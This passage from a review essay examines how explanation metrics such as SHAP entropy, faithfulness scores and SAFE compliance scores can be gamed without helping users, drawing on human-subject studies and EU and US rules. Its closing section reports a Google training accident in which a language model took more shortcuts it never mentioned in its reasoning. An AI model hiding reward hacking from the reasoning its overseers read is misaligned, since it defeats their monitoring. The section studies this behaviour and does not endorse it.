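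The template concerns predictive performance. To limit X-hacking, a plan would also have to fix the range of models, the tolerance, the background data, the number of explainer runs and the rule for choosing the final model. Sharma and colleagues also say that a plan must cover the models and settings in an AutoML search. A plan only to tune a boosted tree and report SHAP values leaves almost all of these choices open. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Multiplicity* that selecting among near-equal models can also change predictions and statistical estimates, and they recommend pre-registration for one-off analyses.

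Registering a complete plan in advance can't make a poor score meaningful. A company could register that it will choose the model with the lowest SHAP entropy among those within 1% of the best accuracy, follow the rule exactly and publish every step. Readers would then know how the company chose the model, but not whether its loan officers understand it better than the other models.

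## Studies of whether better scores help people

Whether a better score goes with more helpful explanations depends partly on how a study measures help. Researchers have mostly used four outcomes:

- Clarity: whether people say that an explanation is clear.
- Confidence: how sure people say they are of their own decisions.
- Accuracy: how often their decisions are right.
- Forward simulation: how often they correctly predict the model's output.

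Ratings of clarity and confidence are opinions, but researchers can check decision accuracy and forward simulation (predicting the model's output) against known answers. These two measures therefore count as human utility, as do faster decisions of the same quality. Some of these outcomes can improve while others get worse. For example, an analyst may find a chart clear and feel surer because of it, but still approve a fraudulent payment.

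### An experiment with eight kinds of SHAP value

The most direct test of SHAP scores is the 2026 experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues. In it, 37 people judged whether cases were risky, completing 3,735 reviews in total. Five of them were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning and SHAP well. The cases came from five datasets covering pregnancy risk, German loan applicants, American home-equity credit, income and real card payments. The researchers trained a logistic regression model and a LightGBM model on each dataset.

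For each case, people saw the model's risk score and the case's feature values. Except in a control condition, they also saw a chart of SHAP values and short sentences derived from it, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Each person saw several kinds of SHAP value in random order, without knowing which kind they were seeing.

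The eight kinds differ only in how the software fills in the unknown features:

- Zero sets them to 0.
- Mean sets them to their averages.
- Uniform draws random values from a fixed range.
- Marginal copies them together from a real case.
- Joint-marginal copies each one from a different real case.
- Conditional favours real cases that resemble the known features.
- Counterfactual uses altered inputs that lead the model to a chosen output.
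- Filtered conditional uses only real cases whose predictions fall in a chosen range.

The researchers estimated the effects with mixed-effects models, regressions that allow for lasting differences between people. They also controlled for the dataset, the model's uncertainty and error on the case, and the reviewer's experience.

The results are odds ratios. If people call 70% of all explanations clear, they would call 78% of a kind with an odds ratio of 1.52 clear, and 61% of a kind with an odds ratio of 0.68. In the table, clarity is relative to the average explanation, while confidence and accuracy are relative to no explanation. The concentration and stability columns give average ranks among the eight kinds, where 1 is best. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

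| Kind | Concentration rank | Stability rank | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.97 | 4.10 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean | 4.39 | 5.21 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | 5.25 | 2.81 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 4.40 | 3.66 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Joint-marginal | 4.98 | 3.51 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
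| Conditional | 5.68 | 4.73 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | 5.17 | 5.21 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered conditional | 2.15 | 6.77 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

### Better scores and more confusing charts

The three kinds that people found least clear have the best scores. Filtered conditional has the best concentration and insertion scores, zero has the best deletion score, and uniform is the most stable. People rated joint-marginal clearest, although it is fifth of eight on concentration and ties for the lowest insertion score.

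Some of these score differences are small compared with how much the scores vary between datasets and models, especially for deletion. The top clarity rating may also be partly due to chance. Marginal and joint-marginal explanations are similar and have the same deletion and insertion scores, yet their clarity ratings are 1.18 and 1.52. The low ratings for zero and filtered conditional are well below what chance would explain.

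Confusing charts also took longer to read. Compared with no explanation, the median review took 16% longer with the zero variant and 11% longer with the uniform variant. The slowest reviews, which the researchers treat as the complex cases, took about as long with an explanation as without one.

No kind of explanation changed accuracy by more than chance could explain, but this doesn't prove that the explanations had no effect. For conditional SHAP values, the standard error implies a 95% range for the odds ratio of about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, that range means they could be right 67% to 81% of the time with one.

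The effect on confidence is clearer, with odds ratios above 1 for all eight kinds. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues single out mean, conditional and counterfactual. Judging by the standard errors, the increase for filtered conditional is also significant at the usual threshold.

Conditional and counterfactual SHAP values raised people's confidence most, even though the software estimated them least accurately. To produce all eight kinds quickly, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the SHAP values, then checked the estimates against a slower calculation. The two methods agreed on the most important feature in 63% of cases for conditional, 53% for counterfactual, and 80% to 90% for the other kinds. People were therefore often surer of their decisions after seeing a chart with the wrong feature at the top.

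Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Confidence is only indirect evidence of this bias. A direct test would compare how often people follow the model when it is wrong, with and without an explanation. In the regression, people were much less accurate when the model's error was large (odds ratio 0.19) but only slightly less confident (0.80). They may have followed the model when it was wrong, or the same cases may have been hard for both them and the model.

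The researchers also tested whether the scores of individual explanations predicted clarity or confidence. They found no positive link for the standard scores. They report a negative link between sparsity and confidence, and take it as evidence against the idea that shorter explanations are easier to understand. But their sparsity measure is the L1/L2 ratio, which falls as credit becomes more concentrated, and they don't say whether they reversed the scale. If they didn't, the negative link would mean that people were more confident with concentrated explanations.

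The table also doesn't show whether more concentrated explanations raise or lower confidence. Conditional is the least concentrated kind and raised confidence most, but uniform is nearly as spread out and had no effect. Even a link with confidence would support a score only if the extra confidence came with better decisions.

The comparison between filtered conditional and joint-marginal is the most relevant to gaming. A developer who switched from joint-marginal to filtered conditional would improve both the concentration and the insertion score without changing the model. Reviewers would find the charts more confusing, with no sign that they would make better decisions.

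### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment varied the explanation and kept the models fixed, so it can't show whether people would benefit from a model trained with an entropy penalty, which might depend on fewer features. It also didn't test whether people could predict the models' outputs, so an explanation may have improved their understanding without improving their decisions.

The charts also had only four bars, while the home-equity data have 22 features and the card payment data have 54, so much of any difference in concentration was not visible. Concentration might have helped more in a longer chart, which would have had more clutter to remove.

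Five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. The findings are not favorable to the explanations such software displays, so there is little reason to suspect commercial bias. But the tasks and the screen resemble the company's products, so the results may not apply to a doctor or a loan applicant. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also say they could not observe how people learn or adapt over longer periods.

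### Fraud analysts and meaningless explanations

In an earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), some of the same researchers had three professional fraud analysts review 1,300 payments for which a deployed model's predictions were uncertain. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, an explainer for models made of decision trees.

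The analysts' accuracy was 62.0% with the data alone and fell to 51.0% when they also saw the score. With explanations, it was 59.7% for SHAP, 58.6% for LIME and 56.5% for TreeInterpreter. Explanations therefore seemed to reverse most of the drop, but the improvement over the score without explanations was not statistically significant.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and a more realistic setup. They lowered the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15%, the rate in the company's real review queue. The analysts could also pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work. Each condition had 500 payments.

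The main outcome was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. Unlike plain accuracy, this measure gives different weights to the two kinds of mistake. With the researchers' settings, approving a fraudulent $100 payment counts as a $300 loss, and blocking a legitimate one as an $80 loss.

They also added two placebo explanations. One showed randomly chosen features, and the other showed features with no plausible connection to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

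| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding a real explanation slowed them down without significantly changing their accuracy or the revenue lost. The placebos did about as well as SHAP, so a developer could have replaced the SHAP values with the timestamp's seconds without measurably harming decisions.

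The analysts were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP (not a significant increase), 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With the placebos, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the information they had as much worse. They could tell sensible explanations from senseless ones, but their decisions were no better with the sensible ones.

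With only three analysts and 500 payments per condition, the study could easily have missed a gain of two or three percentage points in accuracy. The order of the conditions may also have affected the results. The SHAP condition came first among the explanations and the placebos last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore the explanation panel.

The two experiments also show that ratings of explainers can be unreliable. LIME was the three analysts' least favourite explainer in the first experiment, where its explanations drew on only 34 of the 111 features and nearly always included the same one. In the second, which changed the questions and the order of the conditions, the same analysts reported their highest confidence with LIME and gave its information the best ratings. A company that chose its explainer by such ratings could have reached opposite conclusions depending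 on which experiment it used.

### Where the extra confidence comes from

An explanation may raise confidence because it matches what a person already believes. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, tested this in a European country's public employment agency. Counsellors assessed whether newly registered people were at low, medium or high risk of being unemployed for a year or more. Counsellors at all six job centres saw a model's assessment, which they could keep or override. Those at three of the centres also saw the six features that contributed most to the model's assessment according to SHAP.

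The researchers inferred counsellors' beliefs from their decisions. If counsellors consistently raised or lowered the assessment for people with a certain characteristic, they probably regarded it as a strong cause of unemployment. When SHAP listed such characteristics, counsellors became more confident in their final assessment relative to other cases. The researchers assigned whole job centres to see SHAP or not, and there were only six, so differences between centres could affect the result. The researchers consider this highly unlikely.

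Wan and colleagues also point out that counsellors may misread what SHAP explains. If age over 56 appears on the list, it has raised the model's assessment. A counsellor may think this confirms that being over 56 causes long unemployment, which the SHAP value doesn't show.

Training a model to match expert annotations would probably raise experts' confidence for the same reason. Their confidence would then partly measure how well the developer had guessed their beliefs.

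Scores learned from people's ratings have a similar problem. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* introduces PASTA, which automatically scores explanations of image classifiers by predicting which ones people will prefer. It uses a large collection of human judgements, so it should track perceived quality better than entropy does. But the fraud analysts also preferred real explanations to placebos, and still made no better decisions with them. A model trained to score well on predicted preference could produce more appealing explanations without helping the people who use them.

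### Whether faithful explanations help people predict a model

The first large tests of whether faithfulness scores predict how much explanations help people used images. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), people classified photographs with the help of an AI system and maps of the pixels it relied on. The maps were no more effective than showing people similar images from the training data. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, teams of people and AI did worse with the maps than the AI did alone. Automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with the teams' performance.

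People may have managed some of these tasks without using the maps, because they can recognise many objects for themselves. Colin and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided some of this problem by asking people to predict the classifier's answer, including when it was wrong. In a training phase, participants saw images with the classifier's answers and explanations, and then they predicted its answers for new images. The measure of usefulness is

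$$\text{usefulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people trained with explanations}}{\text{accuracy of people trained without them}}$$

If people correctly predict 75% of the classifier's answers with explanations and 60% without, the usefulness is 75/60, or 1.25. A value of 1 means the explanations did not improve their predictions.

Colin and colleagues chose three situations in which someone might want an explanation: finding a bias in a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves, learning the strategy of a classifier on a task too hard for non-experts, and understanding why a classifier fails. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which reports on three such situations, found that attribution methods helped in some but not in others. Across methods and datasets, faithfulness scores such as deletion had a weak and possibly negative relationship with usefulness.

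The researchers also checked whether simpler maps were more useful. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest possible description of a map. Complexity measured this way didn't account for the cases where explanations failed. They suggest that the measure may not match what people find visually complex, or that complexity may not be the main obstacle. A map can mark exactly the right part of an image without showing which property of that part's shape mattered.

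These comparisons can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the explainers' maps also look different. A more faithful map may also be more speckled, and people may do badly because of the speckles. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, therefore varied correctness directly and kept the maps' appearance the same.

They gave 200 online participants a task in which common sense would not help. Each case was a wiggly curve of 200 points, which a simulated AI assigned to class A or B. The class depended on whether a stretch of 30 points contained an added peak or an added valley. Random peaks and valleys of similar size elsewhere made this stretch hard to spot. A coloured band marked the part of the curve that supposedly mattered, but participants had to work out that its shape decided the class.

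One group saw fully correct explanations, with the band over the right stretch. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the band so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 without. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Band in the right place | Predictions correct | People who could describe the rule |
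|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People with the fully correct band did much better than those with the 70% or 55% correct band, so correctness clearly mattered. But raising correctness from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, and the statistical test ruled out a gain as large as ten percentage points. A developer could therefore make a very inaccurate explainer substantially more correct without helping most users. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

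Even with the fully correct band, only 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 80% of the answers, and many others did little better than guessing. Of those 23, 12 could describe the rule, nine described a wrong one, and two found no pattern. So people can learn to predict a model without being able to explain how it works, though such a pattern is hard to put into words.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. With the fully correct band, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% correctness, where most people were close to guessing, 40% and 37% still agreed. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with forward simulation performance when the band was fully correct, and mostly didn't correlate when it wasn't.

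The experiment by Baer and colleagues is the best evidence that faithfulness can help people, but it measured correctness by comparing the band with a location the researchers had chosen themselves. The developer of a real model has no known correct location to compare with and has to use scores like deletion and comprehensiveness, which can rise while an explanation stays the same. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the badly placed bands were useless or harmful.

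### Fewer features and missed mistakes

The argument for concentration is that people understand a model better when they have fewer features to think about. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the strongest support for it. Its pre-registered experiments, with 3,800 participants, compared functionally identical models that differed in the number of features and in whether people could see the model's workings. People who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output.

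This supports the idea behind an entropy penalty more than it supports using entropy as a score. The participants could see how the whole model worked, and the model used only a few features for every case, but low SHAP entropy doesn't guarantee either of these conditions.

The same experiments show that people can predict a model well without using it well. People with clear models were no better at following the model's predictions when doing so would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite another experiment in which how well people predicted a model with the help of explanations did not indicate how much those explanations helped on a real task.

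A company should therefore choose its test to match the purpose of the explanation. Forward simulation is a sensible measure if a loan officer has to tell applicants what would change the bank's decision, but not if the officer has to catch the model's errors. A clear model with few features could score well on forward simulation while making those errors harder to see.

People also use explanations to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to depend on planted signals and tested three types of explanation, including attributions. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to look for. They did worst on signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions could also suggest that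 a model relied on a planted signal when it didn't.

This matters for concentration because a spurious signal can produce a very simple chart. If a model relies almost entirely on one hospital code, its SHAP entropy will be close to 0. The chart helps someone who already suspects the code, but a doctor who doesn't know that the code is misleading will see only a simple explanation.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals. It evaluates explainers by comparing their output for models that rely on a spurious signal with their output for models that don't. A difference shows that the explanations contain relevant information. In practice, a user usually has only one model, so they would have to recognise the signal without a clean model for comparison.

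### When explanations do help

Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance or improved decisions, and work in which some formats helped people predict what a model would do while others had no effect. They also describe two experiments that compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. Wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In a task about architectural styles, wrong explanations also left people less able to do the task alone afterwards.

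These experiments show that people use the content of explanations, at least when it is easy to understand. But they compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, and a higher attribution score usually reflects a much subtler difference. They also measured how well people did the task, so the harm from wrong explanations may have come from misplaced trust rather than a poorer understanding of the model.

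The choice of control group can also make an explanation look helpful. In a study by Lundberg and others, five anaesthesiologists used past surgical data to judge the risk of low blood oxygen, and did better with a system that combined a model's predictions with SHAP explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues object that the study compared this system only with the doctors' unaided judgement. The predictions alone could have produced the whole improvement, as the risk score did for the fraud analysts.

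What people already know may explain some of the remaining differences. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud model used the same signals as the analysts, so the explanations added reading but little new information. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the explanations did add information, because participants had no other way to find the right stretch of the curve. New information isn't always enough, however. A map that highlights a dog's ears won't help people tell two breeds apart if they don't know what to look for there.

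After the second fraud experiment, the analysts described what would help them more. They wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions and whether the information behind them was accurate. They also suggested using the explanation to put the most relevant data first on the screen, so they wouldn't have to scan the whole transaction. A developer could make all of these changes without altering any SHAP values, so none of them would improve an attribution score.

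## What is known from companies, regulators and deployed systems

A company has a reason to raise an attribution score if customers or regulators judge it by that score. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) write in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* that trustworthiness scores are moving from research dashboards into compliance claims and procurement decisions. If a bank buys only models that score at least 0.6, a vendor gains from raising its score from 0.58 to 0.62, even if the bank's loan officers understand the model no better. Researchers have a similar incentive, since a better score makes a new method easier to publish. A law requiring a minimum score could add to these incentives.

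### What EU and US rules require

Papers on explanation scores often cite the EU's AI Act, though neither of the Act's main provisions on explanation requires SHAP or sets a score to reach. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), written when the Act was still a proposal, expected that adopting a technical standard would mean certifying how explainable a system is. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) argues that reliable metrics would help companies show they meet the Act's transparency requirements.

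The first provision, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires companies that develop high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. For explanations, they only have to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide relevant information. The article therefore does not require an explainability metric.

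The second, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects someone, such as a rejected loan applicant. That person has the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* overstates the position when it says any explanation is acceptable today because no metrics exist. An explanation with an entropy of 0 could still fail to be clear and meaningful if the applicant can't follow it.

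The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge those decisions effectively. No attribution score measures whether an explanation does this. The research programme AlgoSoc published a commentary arguing that Article 86 of the EU AI Act may have limited practical effect because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

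An amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, postponed the main high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 86. But that article covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules for classifying them, so it is unclear how people can use the right before December 2027. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, advises companies to continue preparing.

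A score could still be introduced through technical standards. The amendment requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply, and a company that follows such a standard can be presumed to meet the legal requirements. If a standard included a minimum attribution score, companies would have a strong reason to optimise that score.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific main reasons or to tell the applicant how to request them. According to its official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. The commentary is older than SHAP and doesn't require any single method for choosing the reasons.

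The official commentary on Regulation B, a US fair-lending rule, describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons a lender gives for denying credit when it uses a scorecard, which adds up points for each feature. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average among all applicants or among those who only just passed. The features with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. For a scorecard, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed, and the two methods use different background distributions.

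Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 10 for payment history. Compared with the average for all applicants (30 and 25 points), the applicant falls short by 20 and 15, so income is the main reason for rejection. Compared with the average for applicants who just passed (20 and 24 points), the applicant falls short by 10 and 14, so payment history is the main reason. A lender can therefore change the main reason on a rejection notice by switching between two methods that the commentary accepts.

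### The Shapley-Lorenz measure

Although these rules set no score, researchers have proposed several that they intend for compliance. Giudici and Raffinetti (2020), in *Shapley-Lorenz eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that developers use theirs for compliance and that regulators use it to certify and monitor AI systems. Instead of a single prediction, the measure divides up the inequality of all the model's predictions, which they calculate as

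$$LZ(\hat y) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y, r(\hat y))}{n\,\bar y}$$

Here $\hat y$ are the predictions, $r(\hat y)$ are their ranks from lowest to highest, $n$ is the number of cases and $\bar y$ is the average actual outcome. This is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A model that predicts the average for every case gets 0.

The calculation has three steps:

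1. Train a separate model on every subset of the features.
2. Calculate $LZ$ for each model's predictions.
3. For each feature, average the rise in $LZ$ when the feature joins a subset, using the same weights as SHAP.

We can try this on the earlier model $f = 4a + 2b$, treating its four outputs (0, 2, 4 and 6) as the actual outcomes. A model trained on both features reproduces these outcomes and has an $LZ$ of 0.42. A model trained on $a$ alone predicts 1 or 5 and has an $LZ$ of 0.33, while one trained on $b$ alone predicts 2 or 4 and has an $LZ$ of 0.17. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added gives about 0.29 for $a$ and 0.13 for $b$.

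Giudici and Raffinetti demonstrated the measure with a linear regression that predicts daily bitcoin prices from the S&P 500 share index, gold and oil. The values for the three features were 0.336, 0.097 and 0.075, which gives the S&P 500 66% of the total. Its share was 84% when they divided R² among the features instead, and 48% by absolute size when they summed ordinary Shapley values over all days. Top-1 concentration for this one small regression task thus ranges from 0.48 to 0.84, depending on what the analyst divides.

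Some ways of gaming the score don't work on this measure. It uses a separately trained model for each subset of features, so it needs no hybrid inputs. In the mortgage example, where $a$ and $b$ always match, each feature gets half the credit whether the developer deploys $a$ or $ab$. The drawback is that the measure describes a family of models trained on the data, not just the one that makes decisions.

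The data team can still raise the score by redefining the features. If it combines $a$ and $b$ into one index, the index gets the full 0.42, and top-1 concentration rises from 0.70 to 1 without any change in the predictions.

A more basic weakness is that the formula never compares predictions with individual outcomes. Giudici and Raffinetti describe the values as contributions to predictive accuracy. This is reasonable for ordinary linear regression, because its predictions vary only as much as the features explain the outcome. Predictions from other models can vary too much. If a training procedure doubled every prediction's distance from the average, the values for $a$ and $b$ would double to 0.58 and 0.25, although the predictions would be worse. Shuffling the full model's predictions among the applicants would leave its $LZ$ unchanged.

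### From explanations to a compliance score

Later work by the same research group uses a family of measures called SAFE, for sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability. *A statistical package for safe artificial intelligence* (Babaei and Giudici, 2025) expresses them as percentages of "full compliance". Sokolov and colleagues clarify that "compliance score" refers to a statistical composite. A high percentage therefore doesn't show that a system complies with the AI Act.

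The explainability measure, RGE, replaces the Shapley average with a simpler comparison. Giudici, in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, gives the formula

$$\text{RGE} = 1 - \frac{\text{CvM}(\hat Y, \hat Y_{-k})}{G(\hat Y)}$$

Here $\hat Y$ denotes the full model's predictions and $\hat Y_{-k}$ denotes the predictions without feature $k$. CvM is a distance between the two, and $G$ scales it by the inequality of the full predictions. By this formula, removing a feature that the model ignores gives an RGE of 1, the highest possible value.

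Sokolov and colleagues describe RGE as measuring how much predictions change when features are removed. Their results suggest that smaller changes score higher, as the formula implies, although their description could be read the other way. For a logistic regression with 20 features, the geometric mean of accuracy, explainability and robustness was 0.913. None of the three can exceed 1, so explainability must have been at least 0.76, even though removing one of 20 features usually changes predictions little.

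This makes RGE easy to raise when it is calculated by removing features one at a time and averaging the results. Suppose a model has two features with RGE values of 0.6 and 0.8, for an average of 0.7. Adding two columns that the model ignores raises the average to 0.85. If the compliance score is the plain average of accuracy, explainability and robustness, it rises by 0.05. The model's predictions stay the same, and its users have two extra, irrelevant columns to look at.

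RGE also depends on hybrid inputs, because Sokolov and colleagues remove a feature by replacing it with its average. In the mortgage example, replacing $b$ with 0.5 doesn't change the output of the model $a$, but it lowers the output of $ab$ for (1,1) from 1 to 0.5. A developer could therefore change RGE without changing any prediction for a real applicant.

The formula for combining the measures has an even more visible effect. Sokolov and colleagues applied four formulas to two models trained on a German credit dataset. Under their proposed rule, a model passes if its whole 95% confidence interval is above a threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. The table applies this rule with a threshold of 0.60. RMS is the square root of the average of the squared measures, and TOPSIS scores a model by its distances from an ideal case and a worst case.

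| Formula | Logistic regression | Result at 0.60 | Random forest | Result at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 (0.603–0.661) | Pass | 0.672 (0.646–0.700) | Pass |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 (0.492–0.567) | Fail | 0.601 (0.567–0.632) | Undecided |
| RMS | 0.699 (0.678–0.725) | Pass | 0.721 (0.701–0.746) | Pass |
| TOPSIS | 0.380 (0.357–0.406) | Fail | 0.415 (0.394–0.438) | Fail |

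The logistic regression passes or fails depending on the formula. A buyer could prevent this by fixing the formula and a suitable threshold in advance, but Sokolov and colleagues let the operator set the threshold according to its risk tolerance. They do propose a signed certificate that records the model, test data, method and uncertainty, so a buyer could see which formula the vendor used. The proposed fields don't include the models that the vendor tried and rejected, and the confidence intervals don't account for that selection.

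These measures seem to be spreading. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) adds one for fairness. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the SAFE measures, and developers can download the *AXA safeAI package*, which carries the insurer AXA's name, from PyPI. None of this is evidence that AXA or anyone else has gamed the scores, or that a regulator uses them.

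### The missing case from practice

Sharma and colleagues showed how quickly automated search can find a model with a desired explanation, but they state that they present no evidence of such X-hacking "in the wild". They give hypothetical examples of motives, such as a drug company wanting to show that its product is not associated with harmful outcomes. Sokolov and colleagues used a public dataset and a simulation, so their work doesn't show how companies behave either.

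The closest documented behaviour to gaming these scores is in research papers, where researchers do it openly. For example, Saadallah makes the untested claim that an entropy penalty makes models more interpretable. A company that used the same method would have no reason to think it was doing anything wrong.

Accidental gaming of this kind would leave few traces. Suppose a bank's data team trains fifty models with nearly equal accuracy, keeps the one with the tidiest SHAP explanations, and deletes the rest. The team correctly reports the chosen model's accuracy and SHAP entropy, so an accuracy audit finds nothing unusual. Loan officers may not complain either, since explanations can make people more confident without improving their decisions. Someone would have to test whether loan officers understand this model better than one of the deleted ones to discover the problem.

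Outsiders have even less information. Sharma and colleagues note that papers often report data preparation and model tuning poorly, and that detection depends on access to the raw data, code and analysis plan. They propose, among other things, comparing the code with the published description and with accepted practice in the field. An auditor could represent each analysis as a diagram of linked steps and count the edits needed to turn one diagram into the other. This could reveal undisclosed steps, but the bank's team might have used only standard ones. Sharma and colleagues also point out that one author of a paper may deceive readers without the others' knowledge.

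The lack of a case in their paper is therefore weak evidence that companies don't game attribution scores, and no evidence that they often do. A useful audit would need records of every model the team considered, the background data, when the team chose the score, and how well users did with the alternatives.

### An accident with written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported a related accident in "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely", involving the reasoning a language model writes before its answer rather than SHAP values. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

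The accident suggests that training on an explanation can make it less informative about the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. An entropy penalty carries a similar risk if a developer treats lower entropy as proof that the model has become simpler.

The comparison is limited because a language model writes its own reasoning and can leave things out, whereas SHAP values follow a fixed formula, so training can change them only by changing the model's outputs. One training run also can't show how often such effects occur, and Google's figures don't measure whether people understood the model. Google could see the problem because it could identify shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention, but a company that tracks only SHAP entropy has no comparable check.
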